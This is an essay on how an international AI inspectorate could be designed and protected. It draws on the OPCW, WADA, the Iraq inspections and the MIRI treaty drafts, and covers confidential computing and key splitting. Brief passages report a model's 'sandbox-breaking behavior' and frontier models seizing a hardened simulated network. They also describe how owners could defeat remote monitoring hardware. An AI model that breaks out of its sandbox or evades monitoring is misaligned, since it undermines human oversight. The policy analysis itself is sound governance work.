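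A state that cannot remove a director may still be able to block a second term. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council supported him. Any director who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy a government with a veto, and this influence leaves no evidence if the director just delays an awkward report.

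A single longer term would remove that motive. The ICC's judges and prosecutor serve nine years and cannot normally stand again. AI capabilities change every few months, so nine years would be a long time to keep a poor director, and six or seven might suit an AI body better. The director would still need a job afterwards, perhaps with a government or an AI company. The treaty could forbid either for a few years if it provided a decent pension. The same reasoning applies to the deputies and the chief inspector, since a government may find it easier to bargain over their posts than over the director's.

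### Money

The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget in 2002. An OPCW official told the magazine Arms Control Today that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Some observers suspected that other countries voted with the United States to save the organisation's finances. That is plausible but hard to prove, because many of them were American allies that might have voted the same way for other reasons.

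The OPCW was already short of money, and according to the State Department it was carrying out only 55% of the inspections planned for that year. The United States blamed Bustani's management, while he blamed chronic underfunding and said that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget in 2001. If he was right, the United States, a large contributor, had helped cause the failure it then cited as a reason to dismiss him.

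The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules against doping in sport, was in a stronger position when the United States withheld its dues. It gets about half its money from governments and half from the Olympic movement. In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen, and WADA did not challenge this. When the case became public in 2024, American officials accused WADA of failing to investigate properly. WADA asked a Swiss prosecutor to review the case, and he found no sign of favouritism towards China, but this did not satisfy the Americans. In January 2025 it emerged that the United States had not paid its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million, between 6 and 7% of WADA's budget.

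Under WADA's statutes, a country that has not paid may not have a representative on the agency's board or executive committee, so the United States lost its place on both. As a government that helps fund WADA, it could reasonably ask why none of the 23 swimmers received a suspension. But by withholding the money it lost its influence inside the agency, and WADA stood by its decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether the withholding made WADA's staff more cautious about the next Chinese case, or the next American one.

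An AI body should spread its costs widely, even though most of the computing power is in two countries, so that its reserve lasts longer if one contributor stops paying. Suppose the body costs $100 million a year and has $50 million in reserve. If a country that pays 22% stops contributing, the reserve can cover the loss for more than two years. If two countries pay half each and one stops, the reserve lasts one year.

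Assessed contributions, which a formula sets and the treaty obliges every member to pay, are safer than voluntary gifts, but they still depend on governments paying what they owe. At the UN, a member can lose its General Assembly vote once its arrears equal two years' contributions, which gives a government plenty of time to disrupt the body's work before the penalty applies. WADA's rule works much faster and would suit an AI body better, as long as late payers lost only their votes and still had to accept inspections.

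Members could also fix the budget for four years at a time and agree that the old budget continues if they fail to adopt a new one. This would prevent any one country from using every annual budget meeting to renegotiate the inspectors' work. It would not make the US Congress pay, because Congress normally approves spending year by year and can ignore an international obligation. Members should therefore pay part of the money as a deposit when they join. Finance ministries will dislike this, and poorer countries may need more time to pay. Guaranteed income can make an organisation careless, so the longer the budget runs, the more members need independent audits.

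AI companies could easily cover any funding gap, but the body should not accept their money. A donation would give the company's executives the same influence over inspectors that the members had taken away from governments.

### Mandates that expire

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to find out who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW's own inspectors could establish whether an attack had happened but had no mandate to name the attacker. The team attributed several attacks to the Syrian government, Russia's ally, and two to Islamic State. The team's mandate needed regular renewal.

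On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate, two days before they were due to report on an attack that had killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. The report found that the Syrian government had released sarin there. Russia called the team's methods flawed, partly because its members had not visited the town, and offered an extension on terms that required the team to re-examine the case. On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft, and the Council then rejected the Russian text. A day later Russia vetoed a 30-day extension, and the team's work ended.

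Britain and other governments then turned to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team published its first report in April 2020, attributing three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. In January 2023 it also attributed the April 2018 attack on Douma to the air force. That attack took place after the old team had ended and before the new one was created.

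Majority voting therefore allowed the work to resume, but after a seven-month gap and with long delays. The Syrian government also refused to let the new team visit the sites. Russia argued that the vote had gone beyond the chemical-weapons treaty, since only the Security Council could assign responsibility. Most OPCW members disagreed, but the objection matters for an AI treaty because a government thinking of joining will notice that a majority can later give the inspectors a power the government never expected.

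The second mandate was for a panel of experts that reported to the Security Council from 2009 on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea. The panel had up to seven members at first and eight from 2013, including one from Russia and one from China. By early 2024 it was investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. On 28 March Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia had wanted an end date for the sanctions, and complained that the panel had become a tool of Western governments.

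Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024. Its first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. The team can collect and publish evidence, and may do so faster without a Russian member. But it doesn't report to the Security Council on the UN's behalf, and it consists only of the United States and its partners, so other governments can more easily dismiss its findings as partisan. The OPCW's team kept the authority of an international organisation because the OPCW's conference could adopt a new mandate by vote.

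The sanctions on North Korea outlived the panel because they had no end date. Russia could not repeal them without a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. If the panel's mandate had also been open-ended, the same veto would have protected it. Governments that want a temporary body should therefore be careful about letting its mandate lapse without a positive vote, because any state with a veto could then end it. A state would usually do so just after the body had found something that state disliked.

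An AI body's mandate should continue until a majority of all its members votes to end it. This rule could preserve an obsolete institution, particularly if AI development moves away from large data centres but inspectors keep visiting them. A public review every few years would reduce this risk, provided the existing mandate stayed in force while the members discussed the results.

### Two drafts of an AI treaty

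MIRI has published two treaty drafts with opposite answers to these questions. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes between delegating work to international officials and pooling authority in a body that makes decisions for all member states, where the main question is whether each country keeps a veto. The two drafts delegate similar work, and even give their technical staff the same seven divisions, from chip tracking to legal affairs, but they pool authority very differently.

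The earlier draft, in Article III of *If Anyone Builds It*, takes much of its structure from the OPCW. The agreement Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 drops the conference of all members and begins with a council of two members.

| | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
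| Council decisions | A majority, or two-thirds to appoint or recall the director-general | Consensus |
| Other members | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and adopts the budget | No vote, though the council may invite some of them to its discussions |
| Regular budget | All members pay, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members pay, on a scale they set themselves |
| Emergency change to a technical limit | Lapses after 30 days unless a majority approves it | Lapses after 30 days unless all council members approve it |

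Scher and colleagues think decision-making should reflect the power of the United States and China, because no AI agreement can work without them. They also argue that an agreement is easier to change when few governments have to approve changes, which could be valuable in a fast-moving field. The draft centralises as little as possible because the two governments do not trust each other and would want to use their own intelligence services to check compliance. Its precedents are the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, in which each side did its own verification.

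The argument that two governments can reach an agreement faster than 15 holds only if both want one. If they disagree, a council of two would be deadlocked, whereas a council of 15 could still vote. Suppose an incident shows that models trained with less computing power than expected can be dangerous, and the director-general lowers the training limit. Under the later draft, the new limit would lapse after 30 days if either Washington or Beijing objected. Approving a challenge inspection would also require consensus, so a suspected power could block an inspection of itself, although the other could still use its own intelligence gathering.

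The veto may also protect the director-general. The later draft allows the council to recall the director, but recall would presumably need consensus, like the council's other decisions. The United States removed Bustani with 47 other votes, but under a consensus rule neither it nor China could remove a director without the other's agreement. Either could still block a second four-year term, which the draft permits. If the drafters replaced the two possible terms with a single longer one, the director would be fairly secure against pressure from one power, though not against a bargain between the two.

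The earlier draft would let two-thirds of the council recall the director, but does not specify whether that means two-thirds of all 15 members or of those present and voting. A quorum is ten members, so seven votes could be enough under the second reading. Neither draft requires misconduct by the director. The tribunal's reasoning about Bustani might still help a dismissed director, because it relied on general principles of the international civil service, but an explicit power of recall would give the members a better defence than the OPCW had. The director would also need a tribunal with jurisdiction, which UNESCO provided for in its director-general's contract in 1999.

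The earlier draft's funding plan is clearly safer. On the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%, so losing either country's contribution would strain the body's budget but not force it to close. Under the later draft, two countries would at first pay for everything and would both have to agree on the budget. Proposed changes would fail without consensus, which might mean that the previous budget continues, but the draft should state this explicitly.

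### Do formal rules make a difference?

Political scientists have tried to measure how independent international organisations are and whether independence helps them. In *The Independence of International Organizations*, Haftel and Thompson (2006) argued that researchers often assumed such independence without defining it. They identified the design features that make an organisation independent, wrote rules for scoring them, and scored regional integration arrangements such as trade blocs. They then used regression analysis to test explanations for why some scored higher than others. They did not test the effects of independence, so a treaty drafter cannot learn from the study whether independent organisations do better work.

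Ranjit Lall, a political economist at Oxford, tested that directly in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), using 53 organisations that donor governments had rated. The ratings came from Britain, Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, and most covered results, cost-effectiveness and responsiveness to the people and groups an organisation deals with. Lall gave each organisation one score for its autonomy on paper, based on its founding documents, and another for its autonomy in practice, drawn from financial accounts and a survey of the organisations' heads.

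Both scores covered whether the staff proposes policies, drafts the budget and prepares the agenda for the governing body, whether that body decides by majority or by unanimity, and how much money comes from sources other than governments. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match), and with so few organisations this could have been chance. Many organisations evidently did not work as their rules required.

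Autonomy in practice predicted better ratings in five of Lall's six statistical models, while autonomy on paper predicted them in none. Two UN food agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, both had almost universal membership, similar governing bodies and about 4,000 staff. Yet of the 50 organisations Lall ranked, the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest average rating and the Food and Agriculture Organization had the fifth-lowest.

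*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) repeated the analysis with more years of ratings and 54 institutions. For an institution in the middle of the rankings, more autonomy in practice, by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), was associated with a rise to the 74th percentile. The same increase in autonomy on paper was associated with a rise to only the 52nd.

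He found that institutions were more autonomous in practice when they had many working partnerships with charities, research bodies and other organisations, and when governments found their work hard to supervise. Partners who depend on an institution have a reason to protest if a government interferes with it. An AI body could build similar support by working closely with universities and national AI safety institutes. It would have to be more careful with AI laboratories, which might stop defending it once it inspected them.

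Treaty rules may still matter despite these results, because Lall's formal score covers agendas, voting and sources of money but leaves out how members remove a director or how a mandate ends, the rules that mattered most in the Bustani and Syrian cases. Good performance may also earn an institution more freedom, rather than result from it. Lall used a further statistical method to separate the two effects, but says his tests cannot fully establish what causes what. In the University of Oxford's *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory why international institutions fail*, he makes the stronger claim that effectiveness depends on preventing capture by powerful members. That may be right, but correlations cannot support so firm a conclusion.

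The sample is also a poor match for an AI inspectorate. Most of the institutions work on development, health, humanitarian aid and similar subjects, and only about 6% of the intergovernmental ones deal with security. A donor can judge a vaccination programme by the number of children it reaches, but a good inspection report may please nobody. More worryingly for AI, institutions that monitored states' compliance with agreements tended to have less autonomy in practice. Lall attributes this to how easily governments can observe such work. Every member would read an AI inspectorate's reports closely, and the governments with the most advanced laboratories would understand the technology at least as well as the inspectorate's staff.

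The main lesson of these findings for the drafters of an AI treaty is that good rules are not enough. A director with a secure term can still let governments write the agenda, and a council entitled to vote by majority may wait for unanimity out of politeness. The body should therefore publish who proposed each agenda item and how the council decided it, so that outsiders can notice when practice starts to depart from the rules.

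### Would powerful states join?

All these protections make a body less attractive to the governments whose laboratories and data centres it most needs to inspect. A country that cannot block the inspectors, their budget or their mandate may stay out. *Extending Autonomy* (2021), a conference paper on legal immunity, argues that governments are generally wary of giving international organisations more freedom. It argues that they would rather protect an organisation within their own territory, where they control how much protection it gets, than loosen their oversight of the whole institution.

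Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that an elected council of 40 states should approve the panel's experts and its main annual report. The experts could have no current ties to governments or industry. Any council member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' text would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states if all 40 voted. Morse, Trager and Lall considered consensus, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses, too slow for an annual report on AI. Lall regards interference by states as the main threat to international institutions, but the proposal would still let states edit the report, on the reasoning that governments are more likely to act on a report they have helped to approve.

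The General Assembly chose a design with less government control, in which the panel's 40 members are the experts themselves and no council of states edits their findings. In February 2026 it approved the members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. If the Assembly had needed consensus, the United States could have stopped the panel from starting work. But the vote did not oblige any American laboratory to show the panel anything, and an inspectorate could not work without such an obligation.

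Powerful states have sometimes joined strong institutions in which they have no veto. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the OPCW, and none of them can block its conference. They also sit on the IAEA's board, which declared Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 by 19 votes to three, with Russia and China voting against. These precedents are encouraging, but the three countries gave up less than it seems. The IAEA does not inspect their nuclear weapons, and by the 1990s they were willing to renounce chemical weapons. The United States and China are competing to build advanced AI, so they have much more reason to insist on a veto.

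The drafters might persuade the United States and China to accept a narrower veto. Each could block new obligations, such as extending inspections to a kind of facility the treaty does not cover, but not work it had already agreed to. The budget would continue at its previous level, the director would serve a full term, and the mandate would remain in force unless a majority ended it. This would address the fear that other countries will use their votes to invent new duties for the two leading powers, and it would prevent either power from closing an investigation by withholding a renewal.

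Emergency limits on training are harder to classify because they are new restrictions that may also be urgent. One solution is to extend the director's temporary powers from 30 days to perhaps six months, but let a majority of a broad council cancel a limit at any time. Keeping a limit beyond six months would require the consent of both the United States and China. A mistaken limit could cost companies a great deal in those six months, and the United States might reject the arrangement for that reason alone. The drafters would then have to decide whether a shorter period was still worth having, though it would be better than making the limit depend on the approval of the government whose laboratory had caused the emergency.

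Even a narrow veto might not be enough to bring both countries in. A body with a full veto could still do useful work while they cooperated, such as counting chips and recording who had declared what. If the drafters have to accept a full veto, they should at least exempt the director's tenure and the continuing budget, since a government can concede those without revealing any secrets. They could also allow the remaining members to keep the institution and its archives if one of the two powers withdraws. The inspectors would lose access to that country, but the staff would still have somewhere to work and would keep the evidence they had collected.

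## Who should control access to sites, models and evidence?

A government can keep testers away from an AI model without passing a law or leaving a treaty. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before its partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

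The institute kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But Anthropic did not supply Claude Mythos 5.1, and the institute wrote in its letter that no organisation outside the United States had that model, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that in November the institute tested Anthropic's next model before its release.

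The institute gets its access through voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so nobody broke a promise to Britain. Washington also had a respectable reason for its request, since a model that finds security flaws in software endangers any network whose owners have not yet patched them. But a government that wanted to delay an embarrassing test could give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

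Britain is a close ally and has the best-funded institute of its kind. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited the restored access partly to a gathering of AI developers that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. Most international secretariats could not arrange such a gathering. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

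The AI Security Institute is also part of the British government and informs British and allied policymakers. The US government might trust a neutral body more because its staff would not be working for a foreign government, or less because some of them would probably be Chinese.

A treaty could give the home state a fixed head start, say two weeks, to test a model and patch its own systems. The body would then test the model, and the company could not release it until the body had finished or reached its deadline. If the home state blocked the test, it would delay its own company's product, so the company would have a reason to lobby for the inspectors to be given access.

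### Inspectors who served a state

The UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s had the opposite problem. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent the commission most of its inspectors and kept paying them. They also supplied intelligence, which the commission badly needed because Iraq was hiding weapons programmes. The United States flew a U-2 spy plane for the commission.

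From 1996 some inspectors secretly recorded Iraqi radio traffic to learn how Iraq was deceiving them, and foreign intelligence services helped decode the recordings. In 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had worked on the operation, said the commission then received little of what the Americans heard. In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden interception equipment in the commission's remote camera system and had listened to the Iraqi military for three years without telling the commission.

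American officials said they had been helping the inspectors. Some of the eavesdropping helped, but much of the intercepted military traffic had little to do with banned weapons and would have been more useful for planning air strikes. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, just after the inspectors had left. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and now it had evidence. It did not let inspectors back for nearly four years.

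The Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999. The new commission hired its inspectors as UN employees and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue, so they did not depend on their governments for a salary. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them inspection results in exchange. Some former inspectors complained that the new commission had passed over experienced people.

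Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States invaded Iraq anyway in March 2003, and its own search afterwards found no stockpiles either. This is only one case, but the inspectors, who were employed only by the UN, came closer to the truth than the intelligence services did. Staffing rules could not keep those services out entirely, and Blix later said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home.

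An AI body that copied Blix's rules would have to pay engineers enough to hire them itself rather than borrow them from governments, which would be expensive. Some governments would also offer fewer tips about hidden data centres if they got nothing back. The body could partly offset this by telling a government whether its tip had been useful, without saying what else the inspectors saw.

### Who can refuse an inspector or an inspection?

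Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject individual inspectors in advance, but it has very little control over whether an inspection takes place. For a challenge inspection, the OPCW's director-general chooses a team from the inspectors the state has not rejected, and nobody from the accusing or the accused country may join it.

A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council stops it within 12 hours because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The accused state has no right to refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and must let the team into the site within 108 hours of landing. The state may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers at the site.

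The 1998 US act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. The convention does not provide for such a refusal. No president has needed to use this power against a challenge inspection, because no country has ever requested one.

In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons on Ukrainian soldiers, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) opened no official investigation of Russia (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical assistance instead. In November 2024 the OPCW confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained a riot-control agent, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans in warfare, but it did not say who had used it.

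A government that requests an inspection takes several risks. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused government can respond with a request of its own. Five days is long enough to clean a small laboratory, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused will look innocent. If the council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection. Governments can avoid most of these risks by asking for a clarification in private. The procedure has also gone unused for so long that the first request would now look like a major diplomatic attack, which makes it harder for any government to request an inspection.

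The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would reduce the fear of retaliation. An AI body could also hold a few challenge inspections every year at sites it picked by lottery. Most would find nothing, but inspections would become routine enough that those inspected would not take them as an insult.

### Article X of the MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in their AI agreement on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but changed who can stop them. The earlier MIRI draft has its own *Article X*, with different rules on voting and information.

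| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Later MIRI draft | Earlier MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object | Needs consensus in a council that starts with two members | Needs a majority of the council |
| Access | Within about five days of notice | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Within 24 hours of the agency's call |
| Inspectors | The accused can reject names only in advance | Both sides must approve them | Agency officials whom both sides must approve |
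| Yearly limit per country | None | 20, unless the council agrees to change it | 20, unless a majority changes it |
| Who gets the results | All members receive the report | The United States and China receive everything | The council receives what is relevant to the treaty |

If the council does nothing, the chemical treaty therefore lets inspectors in, while the later MIRI draft keeps them out.

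The 24-hour deadline is an improvement for hardware. Nobody can empty a large data centre in a day, and during that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. But an engineer can delete logs in minutes, or send a model's weights abroad over a network, which those searches would not catch. The 24 hours also begin only when the council calls for the inspection, and the draft sets no deadline for the council to decide. The agreement should forbid deletion from the moment a state learns of a request, and treat missing logs as evidence against that state.

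Joint approval of inspectors could let a state obstruct inspections. The draft asks the treaty's technical body to keep lists of approved inspectors, but does not say when a state must raise its objections. A government could reject anyone who understood its chips, or withdraw its approval once a team was ready to leave. A cut-off date for objections, like the one in the chemical treaty, would prevent late withdrawals. Requiring a minimum number of approved specialists would stop a state from leaving only generalists on the list.

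The cap of 20 inspections a year protects a country from harassment, but a large country may have hundreds of data centres. A country that was cheating could also wait until the year's inspections had run out. Inspections that find a violation, or that the host obstructs, should not count towards the cap.

The most unusual rule requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, without filtering or withholding anything. This reverses Blix's policy. A German company that opened its data centre to inspectors would in effect be opening it to American and Chinese intelligence. The rule is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the same article, which require inspectors to pass on only relevant information and the body to protect informants' identities.

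Because the two powers distrust each other, each might refuse to join without access to raw data. But Scher and colleagues would also let a member use force as a last resort against a dangerous AI project, including air strikes on its hardware. The inspectors' raw data would then give two governments the exact locations of potential targets, and Iraq's experience suggests that other members would notice this.

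The drafters could narrow the rule. The United States and China could see all the data about each other, since each would be equally exposed. They could examine raw data about other countries in a reading room at the body's headquarters, with its staff present, and take away only their conclusions. Intelligence officers could memorize some of what they saw there, but not a complete map of a site.

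### Depending less on people

Even if police arrest the inspectors, cameras can keep monitoring a site unless the government unplugs them. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals around the world, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. A seal cannot stop somebody from opening a container, but it shows that they did, so the owner must explain why. A camera can also reveal tampering if it digitally signs each picture with a secret key that it erases when anyone opens its case.

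This arrangement can fail when the inspected state has custody of the evidence, as happened in Iran. From February 2021 the agency's cameras went on recording at several Iranian sites, but Iran kept the recordings and promised to hand them over if it got relief from sanctions. In June 2022 it had 27 of the cameras removed, and the agency never got the recordings it needed to fill the gap in its monitoring. An AI body's devices should therefore send their data abroad as they record it, so that if the transmission stops, the body at least knows when.

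Instruments in a data centre could measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. Training a model currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so limiting those connections would make secret training difficult. The operator could also declare what the chips had been doing, and inspectors could rerun some segments of the work to check. If the operator lied about 5% of the segments, inspectors who reran 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one false segment.

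Confidential computing could let the body test a company's model while keeping both the weights and the tests secret. A processor sets aside a protected area of memory, encrypts the data there and produces a signed statement of which program is running in it. The company could load its weights and the body could load its tests. Once both had checked the signed statement, the program would run the tests and release only the agreed results. The inspector would never hold the weights, so nobody could accuse her of stealing them, and the company could not train its model to pass tests it had never seen.

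Verifiers can collect some information without anyone granting them access. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. One tool is a database that gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and other public material twice a day, which analysts then check by hand. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because researchers could build it without any government's consent. She rates confidential hardware inventories as having low feasibility because they would need a central body with the power to demand them. A database of public material would miss a well-hidden project, but it could show that a country had bought far more cooling equipment than its declared data centres required.

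Scher and colleagues also give states a reason not to expel inspectors. If the technical body cannot be confident about what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Iran faced no such automatic penalty for removing the cameras. But someone still has to confirm that the chips are off, and the inspectors may already have left the country. The draft therefore allows for chips that the council could disable remotely. Others would have reason to steal access to that switch, and no single official should be able to use it.

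### A file with five custodians

The body can divide control over such a switch, or over its evidence, by splitting a cryptographic key. Suppose the investigator from the earlier example has finished her report on State A's company. The body encrypts the report and gives one share of the key to each of five custodians: its own headquarters and the national archives of Switzerland, Brazil, Kenya and Singapore. Any three custodians can combine their shares to open the report.

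The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, but two do not. Take 42 as the key, although a real one would have nearly 80 digits. The software chooses two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and uses them in a formula:

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x²

Each custodian gets the result for one value of x. Headquarters gets f(1) = 52, Switzerland f(2) = 68, Brazil f(3) = 90, Kenya f(4) = 118 and Singapore f(5) = 152. The software then deletes the formula. To recover the key, custodians look for the value of the parabola at x = 0. For the first three, the calculation is:

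(3 × 52) − (3 × 68) + 90 = 42

Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers. Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime, so two shares fit every possible key equally well, and two custodians who conspire learn nothing about the key.

Suppose State A has the investigator arrested in State D. She holds no share, so she cannot open the file however long the police question her. Even if a court in the host state seizes the headquarters' share and Singapore refuses to help because State A has threatened its trade, Switzerland, Brazil and Kenya can still open the report. State A would have to stop three of the five custodians to suppress the report, and obtain three shares to read it secretly.

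If each of five custodians had a 10% chance of failing in a crisis, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing three or more would be about 0.9%, compared with a 10% chance of losing a sole custodian. In practice the failures would not be independent, since a country that can put pressure on Singapore can probably put pressure on Kenya too. The body should therefore choose custodians that depend on different powers for their trade and security, even if some are less convenient to work with.

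The number of shares needed to open the file is a compromise. If any two of the five custodians could open it, it would be easier to leak, but if all five had to agree, any one of them could block access. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design such systems, had to repeat an election because counting the votes required all three trustees' keys and one trustee had lost his. It required only two keys for the new election.

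Each custodian should also store the encrypted report, because a key is useless if the police destroy the only copy of the file. On the day the body collects evidence, it should publish a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file. Altering even one character of the file would change the code. State A could then claim that the evidence was wrong, but not that the body had rewritten it after the arrest.

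The key is most vulnerable when someone creates it or puts it back together, because whoever controls the computer can copy it. The custodians could do both on a computer with no network connection, in front of witnesses from several countries. Alternatively, each custodian could do part of the decryption, so that the whole key never exists in one place. This is harder to run, and the staff of a small archive would need training to do it.

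### What the technology cannot do yet

Splitting a key protects a file after the body has it, but does not ensure that its contents are true. A company could feed false logs into even a perfectly secure recording system. Cameras and signed statements also cannot reveal a data centre that nobody declared. Inspectors would still have to search for undeclared data centres and interview the people who worked there.

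Confidential computing was designed mainly to protect customers from hackers and dishonest cloud staff, but an AI inspectorate has to worry about an owner who can take the server apart. In October 2025 researchers, including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from protected processors and then make an unprotected AI job appear protected. The signed statements also depend on the chip's manufacturer, so China would have to trust keys from Nvidia, an American company, and the United States would have to trust keys from Huawei.

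Scher and colleagues likewise expect that owners could bypass today's remote monitoring. They conclude that until the technology matures, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to stay off. For now, these tools can reduce the number of people the body exposes to arrest, but not to zero. Sealed instruments could let a small local team do the work of a large one, as long as someone could visit to check the seals.

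Frontier models are also becoming a threat to the computers that would hold the evidence. In December 2026 the British institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network that its builders had hardened against attack. A typical run by one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test had no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a router error gave them a better starting position than intended. An inspectorate could defend itself better, but its secrets would be worth far more than $168 to any government with such a model, so it should keep its most sensitive files on machines with no network connection.

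### Checking the regulators instead

Some advocates would put inspectors inside the laboratories. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside the staff, question them and examine the hardware by hand. In Foreign Affairs on 3 December, Trager (2026), an Oxford specialist in AI governance, proposes a body that would send no inspectors into companies. It would set safety standards, judge whether governments had put them into law and enforced them, and publicly name any that had not.

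Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which began as a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration and has grown from 16 members to 40. Members of the proposed AI body would trade AI technology only with countries that met its standards. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Companies that rent out computing power would supply data, and the leading developers would also supply data under separate agreements. Trager thinks governments could set this up within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

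The proposal avoids many of the dangers that an inspectorate faces. Nobody would have to carry model weights across borders or get permission to enter a laboratory in California. Assessors could read American law from another country, and a government that wanted to retaliate would have few people to arrest. The body could also start work before the two powers agreed on anything more ambitious, which matters because AI changes so quickly.

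The drawback is that a country with good laws may still regulate badly. The United Nations' civil aviation agency audits national regulators much as Trager suggests, and it had rated American oversight well above the world average. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found that the American regulator had delegated much of its safety work to Boeing's own employees and had missed the danger in a flight-control system. An AI body that relied on national regulators would miss whatever they missed. It would also depend on the home state, which might be protecting a company it considered vital to its security.

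Trade pressure may also work less well against the countries that matter most. Banks can avoid a small country on a grey list, but the Netherlands and South Korea would hesitate to cut off the United States, which they rely on for defence. Trager admires how quickly the Financial Action Task Force adopted new rules after September 11. Some governments later used those rules against charities, so an AI body that adopts standards quickly would also need a way to correct them quickly.

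Governments could start with the body Trager proposes and also let it investigate when data from computing providers contradict a national regulator's report. The regulator would have 30 days to explain the discrepancy. If it could not, a small team would visit the data centre with the regulator's staff. The US and Chinese governments might still refuse such a visit, but the other members would know which data centre was involved and could decide what to sell to its owner.

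## How can whistleblowers and witnesses be protected?

People who work in an undeclared data centre are the most likely to know about it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective. Both have strong precedents and can test a wider range of claims than a camera or an electricity meter can, from claims about chip production to claims about a company's development practices.

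A government can punish whistleblowers and witnesses much more easily than it can punish inspectors. Inspectors have treaty immunity and usually go home to another country, but an engineer who talks to them has no immunity because she does not work for the body. She and her family also live under the accused government's laws, and if she has a security clearance, telling inspectors what she knows may be a crime.

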